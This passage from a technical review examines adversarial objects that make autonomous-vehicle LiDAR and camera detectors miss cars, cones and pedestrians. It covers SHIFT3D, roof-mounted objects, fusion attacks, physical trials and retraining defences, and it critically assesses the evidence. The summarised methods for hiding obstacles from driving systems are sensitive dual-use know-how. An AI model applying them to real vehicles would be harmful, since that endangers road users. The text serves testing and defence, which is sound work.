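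They then tested PointPillars on the shapes they had found with SST. The coupe scored 0.559, compared with 0.755 for the original and 0.466 for shapes found with PointPillars itself. Over all five cars, the SST shapes had about two thirds of the effect of the PointPillars shapes. This suggests that the two detectors share a weakness, perhaps because they were trained on the same recordings.

Poses found with SST harmed PointPillars' detection little more than random poses did, although Chen and colleagues describe the poses, like the shapes, as highly transferable. The average AUC over the five cars was 0.677 with the SST poses and 0.686 with random ones. For the coupe, the SST poses gave a slightly higher AUC than random poses, 0.691 compared with 0.683. A team that replaces its detector could reasonably keep its old collection of hard shapes as a first test, but it would have to search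 for hard poses again. Nobody tested transfer in the opposite direction, from PointPillars to SST.

### Low cars and cluttered places

Chen and colleagues noticed that generated cars with a low chassis very often fooled the detector. They did not count these cases or test whether lowering only a car's chassis changed the detector's score, so the pattern is a reasonable lead that still needs testing.

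In the pose search, by contrast, the detector tended to fail when the car stood close to trees, bushes, fences or other vehicles, or partly behind them. In one example, moving and turning a sports car reduced its detection score from 0.95 to 0.04. Some of this effect is ordinary occlusion, since a bush in front of a car reduces the number of LiDAR points on it. Requiring at least 300 points per car limits the loss, but 300 points on one visible corner give a detector less information than 300 spread over a whole side. Such cases may be what Jiang and colleagues call hard rather than rare, in which case extra training examples would help less.

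The test uses a lenient 5-metre rule for counting detections. Cars parked side by side stand roughly 2.5 metres apart, so a box around one car can count as a detection of a neighbour that the detector missed. The true losses next to other vehicles may therefore be larger than the table shows. The test also doesn't enforce traffic rules, so it allows positions that are rare on the road and in the training data. The results therefore show that such failures exist, but not how often a fleet would meet one.

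### Real shapes in synthetic returns

A generated car matters more if detectors also miss real cars like it. To check this, Chen and colleagues took 8,000 vehicles from the Waymo recordings, reconstructed each one's full shape from its partial scan, and found the one whose latent code was nearest to a generated car's. They inserted this match in the same pose as the generated car and ran the detector. The matches always scored lower than the original library cars. In the five illustrated examples, the originals scored between 0.41 and 0.91, the generated cars between 0 and 0.14, and the matches between 0.07 and 0.82.

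This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the detector scored a reconstruction of the vehicle instead of the original scan. The reconstruction was a smooth approximation of the vehicle's shape, described by only ten numbers, with simulated LiDAR points on it. Scoring the same vehicle in the original scan would have been a more direct test, and the recordings contain everything needed for it.

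The test also lacks a comparison group. Any car reconstructed from a partial scan might score lower than the library cars, which are clean 3D models. Inserting vehicles drawn at random from the same 8,000 would have shown whether resemblance to a generated car lowered the scores.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matches do not look much like the generated cars. Their loose filter accepted any vehicle that lay closer to the generated car than the all-zero code does, and that code sits near the middle of all the codes the network learned. They suggest that the pool was too small or too uniform, or that some generated cars lie outside the range of real ones. They count the last possibility as an advantage, because such cars can expose failures that no recording contains. That is fair for research on detectors, but a developer deciding what to fix before a release has less reason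 to prioritise a shape that no manufacturer builds than one that is merely uncommon. The method's practical value may lie in its retrieval step, which needs no labels marking unusual vehicles. A company could use generated cars as search queries in a large archive and send the real matches to its labelling team.

### Objects on the roof

Three years before SHIFT3D, Tu and colleagues reported a stronger result using a more contrived object, a suitcase-sized lump placed on the roofs of 6,544 cars in the KITTI recordings. Their headline success rate is 80%, but the rate varied widely by detector. The lump hid 80.9% of the detected cars from one variant of PIXOR and 77.3% from the standard version. Lumps optimised for the other detectors hid 57.5% from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. The attack on PointRCNN almost never worked close to the sensor, because PointRCNN proposes a box at every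 LiDAR point and a nearby car produces more proposals than the lump can suppress.

Tu and colleagues counted a vehicle as "hidden" unless a predicted box matched it with an IoU above 0.7. Some slightly misplaced boxes that SHIFT3D's 5-metre rule would accept therefore counted as misses, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

Lumps optimised for PIXOR hid only 8.2% of cars from PointPillars, whereas those optimised for PointPillars hid 54.9% from PIXOR. Some of the weaknesses a search finds are specific even to one training run. A lump made for one copy of PIXOR hid 77.3% of cars from that copy, but 53.9% from a second copy trained from different random starting weights.

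A side experiment with ordinary cargo gives the most useful numbers for a developer. An unmodified couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR, and an unmodified canoe hid 26.9%. Adversarial changes of up to 3 centimetres raised these figures to 68.6% and 59.5%. People do drive with canoes on the roof, and finding this weakness took no optimisation.

Neither study covers pedestrians. *OBJVanish* tests six LiDAR detectors on 50 generated pedestrians and 50 combinations of objects, but its digital tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator, rather than on recorded scans.

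### Camera detectors

A camera also records colour, so a search can repaint an object without changing its shape. Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, did this with a photorealistic car stored as a neural radiance field. Their program pasted the car into nuScenes images at random positions and optimised its colours, lowering the detector's scores for everything in the picture, including the real cars nearby. (The self-driving company Waabi used the name Adv3D for a different method, which changes vehicle shapes in closed-loop simulation.)

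Pasting in the adversarially painted car lowered the detector BEVDet's mean average precision (mAP), which averages AP over the object classes, from 0.307 to 0.132. When Li, Lian and Chen pasted in the same car with its normal paint, mAP fell to 0.234, so insertion alone explains about two fifths of the loss. The car covers real objects behind it, and because the labels do not include it, the detector also loses points for correctly finding it. The adversarial paint accounts for the remaining drop of 0.10. Cars optimised against four other detectors lowered BEVDet's mAP to between 0.140 and 0.148, almost as far as the car optimised against BEVDet itself.

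In the main experiment in *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) placed a two-metre-tall cylinder 10 centimetres from the rear corner of each target car and tried to make camera detectors miss the car. They ran every test twice, once with a plain grey cylinder as a control and once with an optimised one.

| Detector | Original scenes (mAP) | With grey cylinders | With optimised cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|
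| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 |

Here the insertion accounts for about a fifth of the loss or less, depending on the detector, so the attack causes most of it. Li, Xiang and colleagues also measured how much careless rendering exaggerates an attack. When the program drew the cylinders in front of everything, BEVDet lost 61% of the cars it had found beside grey cylinders, even at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.3. When objects in front of a cylinder hid it, as they would on a street, the loss was 45%. For BEVFormer the figures were 41% and 25%.

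They conclude that the detectors rely too much on what usually stands near a car. The optimised pattern for BEVFormer resembled pedestrians, and a version that started from a cube developed edges like those of traffic cones. This interpretation, like that of the low-chassis pattern, comes from looking at pictures, but real recordings offer an easy way to test it. If pedestrian-like patterns suppress car detections, recall should be lower for parked cars with people standing beside them than for the same kind of car alone.

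Some recent attacks use Gaussian splats, whose colours can change with the viewing angle. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, hid adversarial textures in a splatted car so that they appear only from certain directions. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) extended this method to attacks without access to the detector and tested it on several versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR. These detectors all draw 2D boxes on an image, so the results provide little evidence about 3D detection. They matter more to companies that test their software in splatted scenes from outside suppliers, since someone could tamper with a scene before delivery.

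### Cameras and LiDAR together

In tests on research models, combining sensors has repeatedly given less protection than expected, even though an object that fools one sensor may not fool the other. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, fooled a camera-LiDAR detector by changing only the image. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports the same for six such detectors, with mAP falling from 0.824 to 0.353 in one test. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car by adding a few LiDAR points above it, without changing the image.

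All three attacks disturb one sensor at a time, whereas a physical object with an odd shape and colour changes the data from both. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) optimises one coloured mesh against both sensors. The newest work of this kind, *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), uses a traffic cone made of 15,819 flat Gaussian discs. The program can recolour the discs and move them in or out by up to 10 centimetres. The researchers placed the cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car in nuScenes recordings and put the altered version in the data from one sensor, the other, or both.

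| Sensor that receives the altered cone | BEVFusion (mean score) | DeepInteraction (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| LiDAR only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

Both detectors combine camera and LiDAR data, but BEVFusion depends mainly on LiDAR to find the cone, while DeepInteraction depends almost entirely on the camera. An engineer therefore can't tell whether one sensor can make up for the other just from knowing that a car has both. A swap test like this one can show whether it does, and requires no new search once the altered object exists.

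The study also shows how easily inserting an object can distort the result. BEVFusion combines the latest LiDAR sweep with nine earlier ones. If the program adds an unaltered cone to the latest sweep only, the score falls from 0.443 to 0.327 because the cone is missing from the earlier sweeps. An engineer who overlooked this would wrongly attribute the drop to the detector rather than the test.

Cui and colleagues kept only the 181 of 450 placements in which all three of their detectors found the unaltered cone with a score of at least 0.3. In the other 60%, at least one detector failed to find an ordinary cone a few metres ahead. Either these detectors are poor at finding cones or the inserted cone does not look real enough, and the study's results cannot show which explanation is right.

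Distance also limits the danger. On BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, the altered cone scored 0.07 at 6.5 metres but 0.60 at 10 metres. A car moving at 10 metres per second needs about 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so its software must detect the cone well before the car is 6.5 metres away, where this attack works best.

### From misses to a named failure mode

A development team cannot tell what to fix from a folder of 500 unusual cars alone. To test the low-chassis pattern, for example, the engineers would first measure ground clearance, or a similar quantity, on all the generated cars and check that it separates the missed ones from the rest. Then they would change only the clearance. They could lower an ordinary coupe's underbody by 2 centimetres at a time, keep the pose and scene fixed, and plot the detector's score. If the score does not fall, the misses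 came from some other feature that the low cars happened to share, perhaps a flatter windscreen.

Suppose the archive of real recordings contains 200 low cars, and the engineers choose 200 ordinary cars at similar distances and with similar numbers of LiDAR points. In the original scans, the detector finds 160 of the low cars (a recall of 0.80) and 184 of the ordinary cars (0.92). The difference is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

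At this stage the problem is best named by its conditions, for example "cars with less than 12 centimetres of clearance, seen from the side at 15 to 50 metres". The team can then choose a set of recordings that meet those conditions, set a minimum recall, and test every new version before release. With a name like "unusual cars", nobody would know which data to collect or when the problem is solved. The two copies of PIXOR are a good reason to repeat the search as well as the test, since retraining can remove one weakness and create another.

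To judge how urgent the problem is, the engineers would replay the scenes through the tracker and any other sensors to see whether the misses last for one frame or for two seconds. They would also estimate how often the fleet meets such vehicles. Roof cargo would probably be a high priority because so many cars carry it, even though the effect of an unaltered couch is modest. A car tilted by 6 degrees across a lane would be a lower priority unless it had just crashed, when detecting it matters a great deal.

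### When a search finds nothing

PIXOR is the clearest example of why a failed search for adversarial objects doesn't show that a detector is safe. A gradient search gets no signal from the standard version, but the genetic algorithm of Tu and colleagues hid 77.3% of the cars from it. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) describes another workaround, which is to take the gradients from a similar detector and keep a step only if it also lowers the target's performance.

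Even with gradients available, the result can depend on how the search represents the object. Cui and colleagues compared their Gaussian cone with a mesh version adapted from MSF-ADV, a 2021 method. Against BEVFusion, changing the object's shape succeeded in 60% of placements with the Gaussian cone but only 3% with the mesh, although the mesh's shape was allowed to change more. Against DeepInteraction, the mesh did better, succeeding in 73% of placements compared with 34% for the Gaussian cone. Testing with only one of these representations would therefore make one of the detectors look much safer than it is.

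A search can also miss failures because of how it is designed. SHIFT3D draws only on a library of cars, so it will never test a flatbed trailer. It also never places a car closer than 15 metres.

Random sampling can put an upper bound on a detector's miss rate. If 500 independent draws produce no miss, the rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6%, with 95% confidence. A car that passes 1,000 vehicles in an hour could still miss six of them, and the bound holds only if the draws resemble the vehicles it will pass. A gradient search provides no such bound, because its 40 steps are neither independent nor drawn from traffic.

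## Tests with real sensors: printed objects and pedestrians carrying things

Every failure described so far happened in software, where a program added the object to a recording and calculated each LiDAR point on it. On a real road, the sensor adds its own errors, a printer or a person reproduces the planned shape only approximately, and the car is rarely exactly where the simulation put it. A shape that fools the detector only when every point lands in the right place would stop working under these conditions. A fair test also needs an ordinary object of the same size in the same spot for comparison, because detectors miss many ordinary objects too.

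### Printed boxes and traffic cones

In 2019, Cao and colleagues published an early test of this kind using LiDAR-Adv, a method that reshaped a cube until Baidu's Apollo platform stopped detecting it. In simulation, the method hid a cube with 50-centimetre edges at 32 of 45 combinations of position and heading, and a 75-centimetre cube at 23 of 45. For the road test, they optimised a single shape for many positions and headings at once, printed it at full size and drove past it in a car carrying a 64-beam Velodyne LiDAR.

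Two years later, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. Their method, MSF-ADV, dents an object's surface, which shifts its LiDAR points and changes how it looks in the camera image. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object, because then no rule for merging the two results could recover it. In simulated tests on 100 KITTI scenes per type of object, the method hid traffic cones and benches in every scene and toy cars in at least 91%.

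The dents moved each corner of the cone's mesh by about 3.3 centimetres on average. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the particular shape mattered much more than roughness. Still, the networks had detected the undamaged cone in every one of those scenes, so random dents did cause some failures, and randomly dented cones are a crude stand-in for worn ones.

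The table shows what happened in front of real sensors.

| Test | Ordinary object detected | Altered object detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: full-size box, LiDAR | 12 of 18 frames | 0 of 36 frames |
| 2021: full-size 75 cm cube, LiDAR | 84 of 99 frames | 1 of 108 frames |
| 2021: miniature cone, camera and LiDAR | 19 of 20 positions | 2 of 20 positions |
| 2021: the same cone, older LiDAR network | 16 of 20 positions | 3 of 20 positions |

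The effect clearly survived printing, but the frame counts overstate the evidence. At ten frames per second, 36 frames cover less than four seconds, and successive frames contain nearly the same scan. Each of the first two rows is evidence about only one printed object at one site. The two studies also share most of their authors, the sensor model and the Apollo platform, so the second is not an independent replication. Apollo also missed the ordinary 2019 box in a third of its frames, which suggests that the box was hard to detect to begin with.

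The full-size tests covered only LiDAR, because the 2021 team lost access to its vehicle. To include a camera, the researchers printed a cone at 1:6.67 scale, put it on a paper road and recorded it with a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. They then scaled the points up to full size, which also multiplied the sensor's distance errors, so an error of 1 centimetre became almost 7. The ordinary cone's points were scaled up the same way, but the networks still detected it at 19 of 20 positions.

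The short test distance is a bigger problem. The miniature cone stood the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres ahead of the car. According to Cao and colleagues, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs about 7 metres to stop, so at that speed it would hit a cone it first detected at 3 metres. Their evidence that the cone stays hidden further out comes from simulation, where success rates were above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 metres.

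### One framework for several attacks

These studies used their own objects, detectors and distances, so their attacks are hard to compare. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a common framework that lets researchers swap the starting shape, its placement, the loss and the detector. For their main comparison, they put a ball on the roofs of cars in KITTI recordings, much as Tu and colleagues had done, and reshaped it to fool each of five detectors. They then tested the resulting shapes on KITTI-CARLA, a dataset that imitates KITTI in the CARLA simulator.

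Their success measure is the relative loss of average precision. If p₀ is the precision on unaltered cars and pₐ the precision with the object on the roof, then

attack success rate = (p₀ − pₐ) / p₀

On KITTI, the optimised ball lowered PointPillars' precision from 77.6% to 43.5%, a success rate of 44%. The test requires an IoU of 0.7, so the 44% can include cars that were detected but with poorly fitting boxes. When Cheng and colleagues scored the same boxes from above, ignoring height, the success rate was 23%. Part of the difference probably comes from boxes that stretch upwards to include the ball. If a detector draws a car 1.5 metres tall as 2.2 metres tall, the IoU falls to 0.68 and the car counts as missed, but a planner would still brake for it.

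The table gives the success rates for the other four detectors, with a plain ball as the control.

| Detector | KITTI, plain ball | KITTI, optimised ball | CARLA, plain ball | CARLA, optimised ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

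On KITTI, optimisation helps against every detector, but in CARLA the optimised ball is no better than the plain one against three of the four. For these three, the effect of having something on the roof transferred but the benefit of optimisation did not. This reading is more accurate than Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that their objects transfer well between datasets. If moving from recordings to a simulator can erase the benefit of optimisation, moving to a real sensor might too.

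The CARLA percentages are not directly comparable with the KITTI ones because KITTI-CARLA has no labelled boxes. The researchers instead treated each detector's output on clean scenes as the truth and counted any change from it as an error. PointPillars is an exception to the pattern. In four simulated traffic scenes, its average precision was 0.59 for ordinary cars, 0.51 for cars with a plain ball and 0.34 for cars with an optimised ball.

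Finally, Cheng and colleagues printed one of their objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They report that it fooled the detector, and provide a photograph and a scan but no detection rate. One success proves that such a transfer can happen, but shows only that the true success rate is above 5%, with 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten independent trials would raise that bound to 74%. The trial also needed a printed plain ball for comparison, since the CARLA results suggest that the plain ball might have worked as well.

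They leave real-world tests out of their standard protocol because such tests are expensive, complex and hard to reproduce. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but one printed object is not enough to support their further claim that simulation is an effective proxy for physical feasibility.

### Simulated pedestrians

The main study of pedestrians is *OBJVanish* (October 2025), by Li, Wang and colleagues. They first measured in CARLA which changes to a pedestrian lower the detection rate. Two tests altered the structure of a lone figure, in ways they call topology and connectivity, and a third changed its reflectivity, or how strongly it reflects laser light. The fourth left the figure unchanged but gave it objects to carry, such as boxes and umbrellas. A detection counted if the predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true one. These are the detection rates in the first of three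 scenes.

| Detector | Unaltered | Topology | Connectivity | Reflectivity | Carried objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 89.6% | 52.1% | 82.4% | 73.6% | 37.6% |
| IA-SSD | 83.6% | 23.4% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| SAFDNet | 91.0% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 36.1% |
| VoxelNeXt | 83.1% | 82.9% | 73.4% | 73.1% | 26.2% |
| HEDNet | 87.0% | 83.3% | 79.8% | 75.7% | 30.1% |
| PDV | 81.3% | 81.0% | 67.0% | 69.5% | 21.1% |

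Changing the topology strongly affected PointRCNN and IA-SSD, which work on individual points, but barely affected detectors that first group the points into small cells. Carried objects sharply lowered detection for all six detectors. The pattern was the same in the other scenes, where the average detection rate was about 87% for unaltered pedestrians and between 20% and 26% for those carrying objects.

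A second experiment, in which Li, Wang and colleagues covered parts of a simulated person with cubes, may explain why. Covering the torso defeated the detectors 80.4% of the time on average, covering the feet 78.1%, and covering the head 52.3%. If detectors recognise people mainly by the torso and where their feet meet the ground, many carried objects would interfere with detection just by blocking those areas.

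The scoring rule may account for part of the drop. Suppose the true box encloses only the person, who is 60 centimetres deep, and the detector draws one box around the person and a load of the same depth. The IoU is then 0.5 and the detection fails the test, even though the detector has found an obstacle that a car could brake for. The researchers counted their later attacks as successful only if no box reached an IoU of 0.1, so this problem does not affect those results.

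The search over the verb, object and pose in a text prompt had an average success rate of 87.7% across the six detectors, compared with 71.0% for randomly chosen prompts and 62.8% for a search that varied only the verb. In simulation, then, most of the attack's success comes from giving the person something to carry, and the full search adds about 17 percentage points over random prompts.

### On the test field

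For the physical trial, the researchers limited the search to everyday objects they already had, so they didn't need to print any. They parked a car with a 128-beam RoboSense LiDAR on a test field for autonomous vehicles and recorded five participants walking outdoors, one of whom carried the chosen objects. They evaluated ten poses. The team adapted the KITTI-trained detectors to the new sensor using about 5,000 labelled frames from real scans.

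In the basic setting, the person walked slowly towards the car in sunshine. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

| Condition | Attack success, mean of six detectors | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Basic setting, 128 beams | 86.5% | 81.6–90.6% |
| 64 beams | 89.0% | 85.2–95.0% |
| 32 beams | 93.6% | 90.6–96.2% |
| Walking across the car's path | 78.8% | 72.0–83.2% |
| Cloudy weather | 86.6% | 82.8–92.8% |
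| Faster movement | 86.2% | 81.4–91.5% |

The attack succeeded more often when the sensor had fewer beams, as expected if the detectors need enough points on the visible parts of the body. Weather and speed made little difference. The attack worked less well when the person crossed the car's path, possibly because a load carried in front doesn't cover the torso from the side. Crossing pedestrians are a common reason for a car to brake.

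These rates are high and come from tests with real people and a real sensor, but three omissions make them hard to interpret. *OBJVanish* does not give the number of frames or walks behind each percentage. A rate of 86% over ten poses could mean that the attack always worked in about nine poses and never in the other, or that it failed in about one frame in seven in every pose. In the second case, a tracker could often start a track from an occasional detection and maintain it through the gaps.

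The paper also gives no distances for the physical trial, although the results of the simulated attacks varied strongly with distance. Missing a person 60 metres away matters much less than missing one at 10 metres, because the car still has time to detect the person later.

The third and most serious omission is a detection rate for people who carried nothing, which the other four participants could easily have provided. If the adapted detectors found 95% of people with empty hands, the carried objects caused nearly all of the misses, but if they found only 50%, weak detectors account for a good part of the 86%. The adaptation data also matters, because if the 5,000 frames contained only people with empty hands, the detectors would have had no chance to learn what a person carrying something looks like in this sensor's scans.

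Some of the test conditions are also unclear. The team lists only the 128-beam sensor, so the results for 32 and 64 beams presumably come from thinned-out scans. The discussion of speed refers to the vehicle's speed, but the vehicle was parked during the physical trial.

### An attack or an ordinary load?

Li, Wang and colleagues call their figures adversarial, which fits how they were found, since an algorithm picked the combinations that lowered the score. The label is a poorer description of what might happen on a street. Few people would deliberately hide from an approaching car, because they could be run over, but plenty carry boxes or walk under umbrellas for their own reasons. The altered traffic cone is different because random damage rarely produces its effect, so a cone with just those dents would probably be someone's deliberate work.

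A company should respond differently to an attack than to an ordinary edge case. The risk from an attack depends on whether anyone has the motive, the skill and knowledge of the detector, and a defence that works today may fail once an attacker adapts. The risk from an ordinary edge case, such as a pedestrian with a bulky load, depends on how often the fleet meets it, which the company can count in its own recordings. Since no attacker is adapting, collecting more examples is a sensible first response.

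One argument for keeping the word "attack" is that the search finds the worst combinations and ordinary people don't. The 71.0% success rate for random prompts weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. A random prompt can describe something nobody does, and the text-to-3D generator sometimes misplaces an object, such as an umbrella that ends up far from the leg it should be next to. A generated figure might also be harder to detect than a real person even when empty-handed.

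A trial could answer the question by recording the same people walking the same path under four conditions: empty-handed, carrying loads however they like, carrying the combinations from the search, and carrying those same objects in randomly assigned arrangements. Suppose the detector finds 90% of the people with empty hands, 60% of those carrying loads however they like and 50% of those carrying the combinations from the search. Most of the drop would then come from an ordinary weakness that the search happened to expose. If the figures were 90%, 88% and 50%, the developers would have a security problem and relatively little reason to worry about pedestrians carrying everyday loads.

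### What a simulated scan leaves out

Simulation differs from the road partly because some laser pulses reflect too weakly to register. *LiDARsim* (2020), which describes a simulator built from real scans, reports that real sensors recorded about 10% fewer points than ray casting predicted. According to *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022), the CARLA simulator removes points at random, without modelling the material. For a pedestrian carrying something, which points are lost matters more than how many. Losing 10 of 100 points at random makes the figure slightly thinner, but the torso disappears if those 10 points all belong to a dark coat.

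Material also affects the strength of the returns that reach the sensor. Many detectors use this strength as an input, along with each point's three coordinates. Cheng and colleagues set the strength to zero for every point to study shape alone, and the SHIFT3D detectors ignored it. In the first CARLA scene of *OBJVanish*, changing a pedestrian's reflectivity lowered detection by 7 to 16 percentage points. The plastic in a printed object could therefore add to or reduce the effect of its shape.

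Noise can raise or lower detection scores. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise to their four simulated traffic scenes, average precision rose from 0.59 to 0.66 on ordinary cars but fell from 0.51 to 0.36 on cars with a plain ball on the roof. One explanation for the rise is that a detector trained on real scans has learned from noisy data. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023), which compared closely matched real and simulated scenes, also reports that adding noise to the simulated data improved detection. In the same study, a PointRCNN trained on real data scored higher on simulated scenes than on real ones, so simulator scores can overstate how well a detector performs on real scans.

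Real sensor noise is also more complex than the noise simulators usually add. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, describes it as correlated over time and dependent on motion, temperature and surface. Correlated errors could cause a detector to miss an object in so many consecutive frames that the tracker loses it.

The arrangement of the beams can distort a simulation more than any of this. In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations*, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) compared a RoboSense Ruby Plus with three simulated versions of it in CARLA. The real sensor concentrates 104 of its 128 beams in a band of about 10 degrees near the horizon, roughly 0.1 degrees apart. By default, CARLA spreads all 128 evenly over 40 degrees, 0.3 degrees apart. A person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres would show up as about 32 rows of points with the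 real spacing and about 10 with CARLA's default.

To score each imitation, they sorted the frames into distance bins one metre wide and compared the average number of points on the object in each bin:

DSS = max(0, 1 − (1/N) Σ_i |s_i − r_i| / r_i)

Here s_i and r_i are the simulated and real point counts in bin i, and N is the number of bins. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. CARLA scored 0.21 for a pedestrian and 0.27 for a car with the default beam layout, and 0.56 and 0.71 with the real beam angles. Even then, the simulated pedestrian generally returned fewer points than the real one, partly because the two figures differed in size and shape. Each score comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the layouts is large. *OBJVanish* found higher attack success with fewer beams, so a simulator that puts too few points on a pedestrian could overstate the attack's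 success.

A real beam also has width. A beam that spreads by 0.1 degrees is 5 centimetres wide at 30 metres, so part of it can hit the edge of an umbrella and the rest the person behind it. Some sensors record both reflections, but most simulators of the kind described here trace an infinitely thin ray and stop at the first surface. In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) studied which LiDAR effects change the behaviour of a complete driving system. They advise against ignoring these secondary returns, and also name material reflectance, accurate object shapes and motion blur as important. Glass and water can also make objects appear where there are none, according to *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022).

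Motion blur arises because a spinning LiDAR takes time to complete a sweep. A cone half a metre wide, 7 metres ahead, spans about 4 degrees of the sweep. At ten sweeps per second, the beam crosses it in 1.1 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 25 miles per hour moves 1.3 centimetres. MSF-ADV's dents are at most 2 centimetres along each axis, so the blur is large enough to disturb them unless the software corrects for the car's motion. A pedestrian hardly moves in a millisecond, but some detectors stack several sweeps. Over ten sweeps, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.35 metres, and the points from the body and the load it carries smear together. A test with a parked car and a stationary object would not show either effect.

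The last limitation is that these trials did not test the whole car. *OBJVanish* acknowledges that it attacked only LiDAR, whereas many vehicles also carry cameras, and a person holding a large box may look ordinary in a camera image. Of the physical trials described here, only the one with the miniature cone tested both LiDAR and cameras, and none used radar. No team put its object in the path of a car that was driving itself, which Cao and colleagues ruled out because of cost and safety.

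## Retraining detectors on generated objects: what improves and by how much

Once a search has produced a few thousand objects that a detector misses, engineers can retrain the detector on them. The program that inserts an object has its exact position, so it can supply the correct bounding box without a human labeller. Teams at Cruise, at Uber, and at the Technical University of Munich with BMW have tried this with LiDAR detectors. All three report better detection of altered objects, but the size of the gain varies widely, as does how much of it comes from the hard shapes themselves.

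### The SHIFT3D pilot

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a trained PointPillars detector on 2,000 scenes with generated cars, using a very low learning rate (10⁻⁷) and a single pass through the data. They tested it on 500 other scenes with cars derived from the same five base models. For ordinary traffic, they report average precision (AP) on the standard Waymo task, given here for the easier of its two difficulty levels.

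| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated cars, AUC | 0.482 | 0.514 | +0.032 |
| Unaltered inserted cars, AUC | 0.751 | 0.774 | +0.023 |
| Ordinary Waymo vehicles, 3D AP | 61.0 | 61.2 | +0.2 |
| Ordinary Waymo vehicles, AP from above | 82.3 | 82.6 | +0.3 |

After fine-tuning, the generated cars were still much harder to detect than the unaltered ones. The gap shrank by only about 3%, from 0.269 to 0.260. Most of the improvement on generated cars also appeared on unaltered ones. The detector may simply have become more familiar with inserted cars, whose points come from a smooth computer model and have no lost returns.

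A general rise in confidence would produce the same pattern. The AUC is the mean score of the inserted cars, so it rises whenever their scores do, while average precision depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning had raised every score by 0.03, including those of false boxes, the AUC would have risen by 0.03 and average precision would not have changed. A developer could get the same detections without fine-tuning by lowering the detection threshold from 0.50 to 0.47. Comparing recall before and after fine-tuning, at the same number of false boxes per scene, would show whether the detector had improved or only become more confident.

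Chen and colleagues do not report a new attack on the fine-tuned detector or a control model fine-tuned on unaltered insertions. Both omissions matter because the test cars came from a search against the detector's original weights, and such objects are less effective against any other weights. For example, the roof lump made for one copy of PIXOR hid far fewer cars from a second copy, even though neither copy had received defensive training.

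The test streets may not have been new either. The main experiment placed each of five cars in 500 scenes, for a total of 2,500. The pilot used the same number, 2,000 for fine-tuning and 500 for testing. If the pilot's scenes came from the main experiment and all five cars were placed on the same 500 streets, nearly every test street also appeared in the fine-tuning data with a different car.

Chen and colleagues call this a pilot, and they used very little fine-tuning, which did no visible harm to ordinary detection. A longer run with a higher learning rate might achieve more, or might do damage that such a small run could not reveal.

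### Random lumps on car roofs

Tu and colleagues trained defended versions of PIXOR in two ways. One used random shapes that were not optimized to fool the detector. In every training scene, they joined 50 to 200 random points into a solid lump, cut pieces off its surface, and put it on the roof of a randomly chosen car.

The other was adversarial training, in which the lump adapts to the detector as the detector learns. A full search after every update would have taken too much computation, so they changed the lump by one step per detector update and restarted from a new random lump every 30 steps.

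They then ran the search again on each defended detector. The table gives the percentage of cars each object hid. The "plain" column shows results for the unaltered object on the undefended detector, and the other columns show results for objects the search altered.

| Object on the roof | Plain, undefended | Altered, undefended | Altered, after random lumps | Altered, after adversarial training |
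|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form lump | – | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Couch | 23.3 | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 26.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Table | 18.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Cabinet | 20.7 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Chair | 14.1 | 23.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Bicycle | 19.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

The gains held against a fresh attack. Averaged over the seven objects, the attack success rate fell from 52% to 12% after training with random lumps and to 9% after adversarial training. Random lumps therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement that adversarial training did. The original detector seems to have failed mainly because its training data included very few objects on car roofs, so training with almost any roof object could help.

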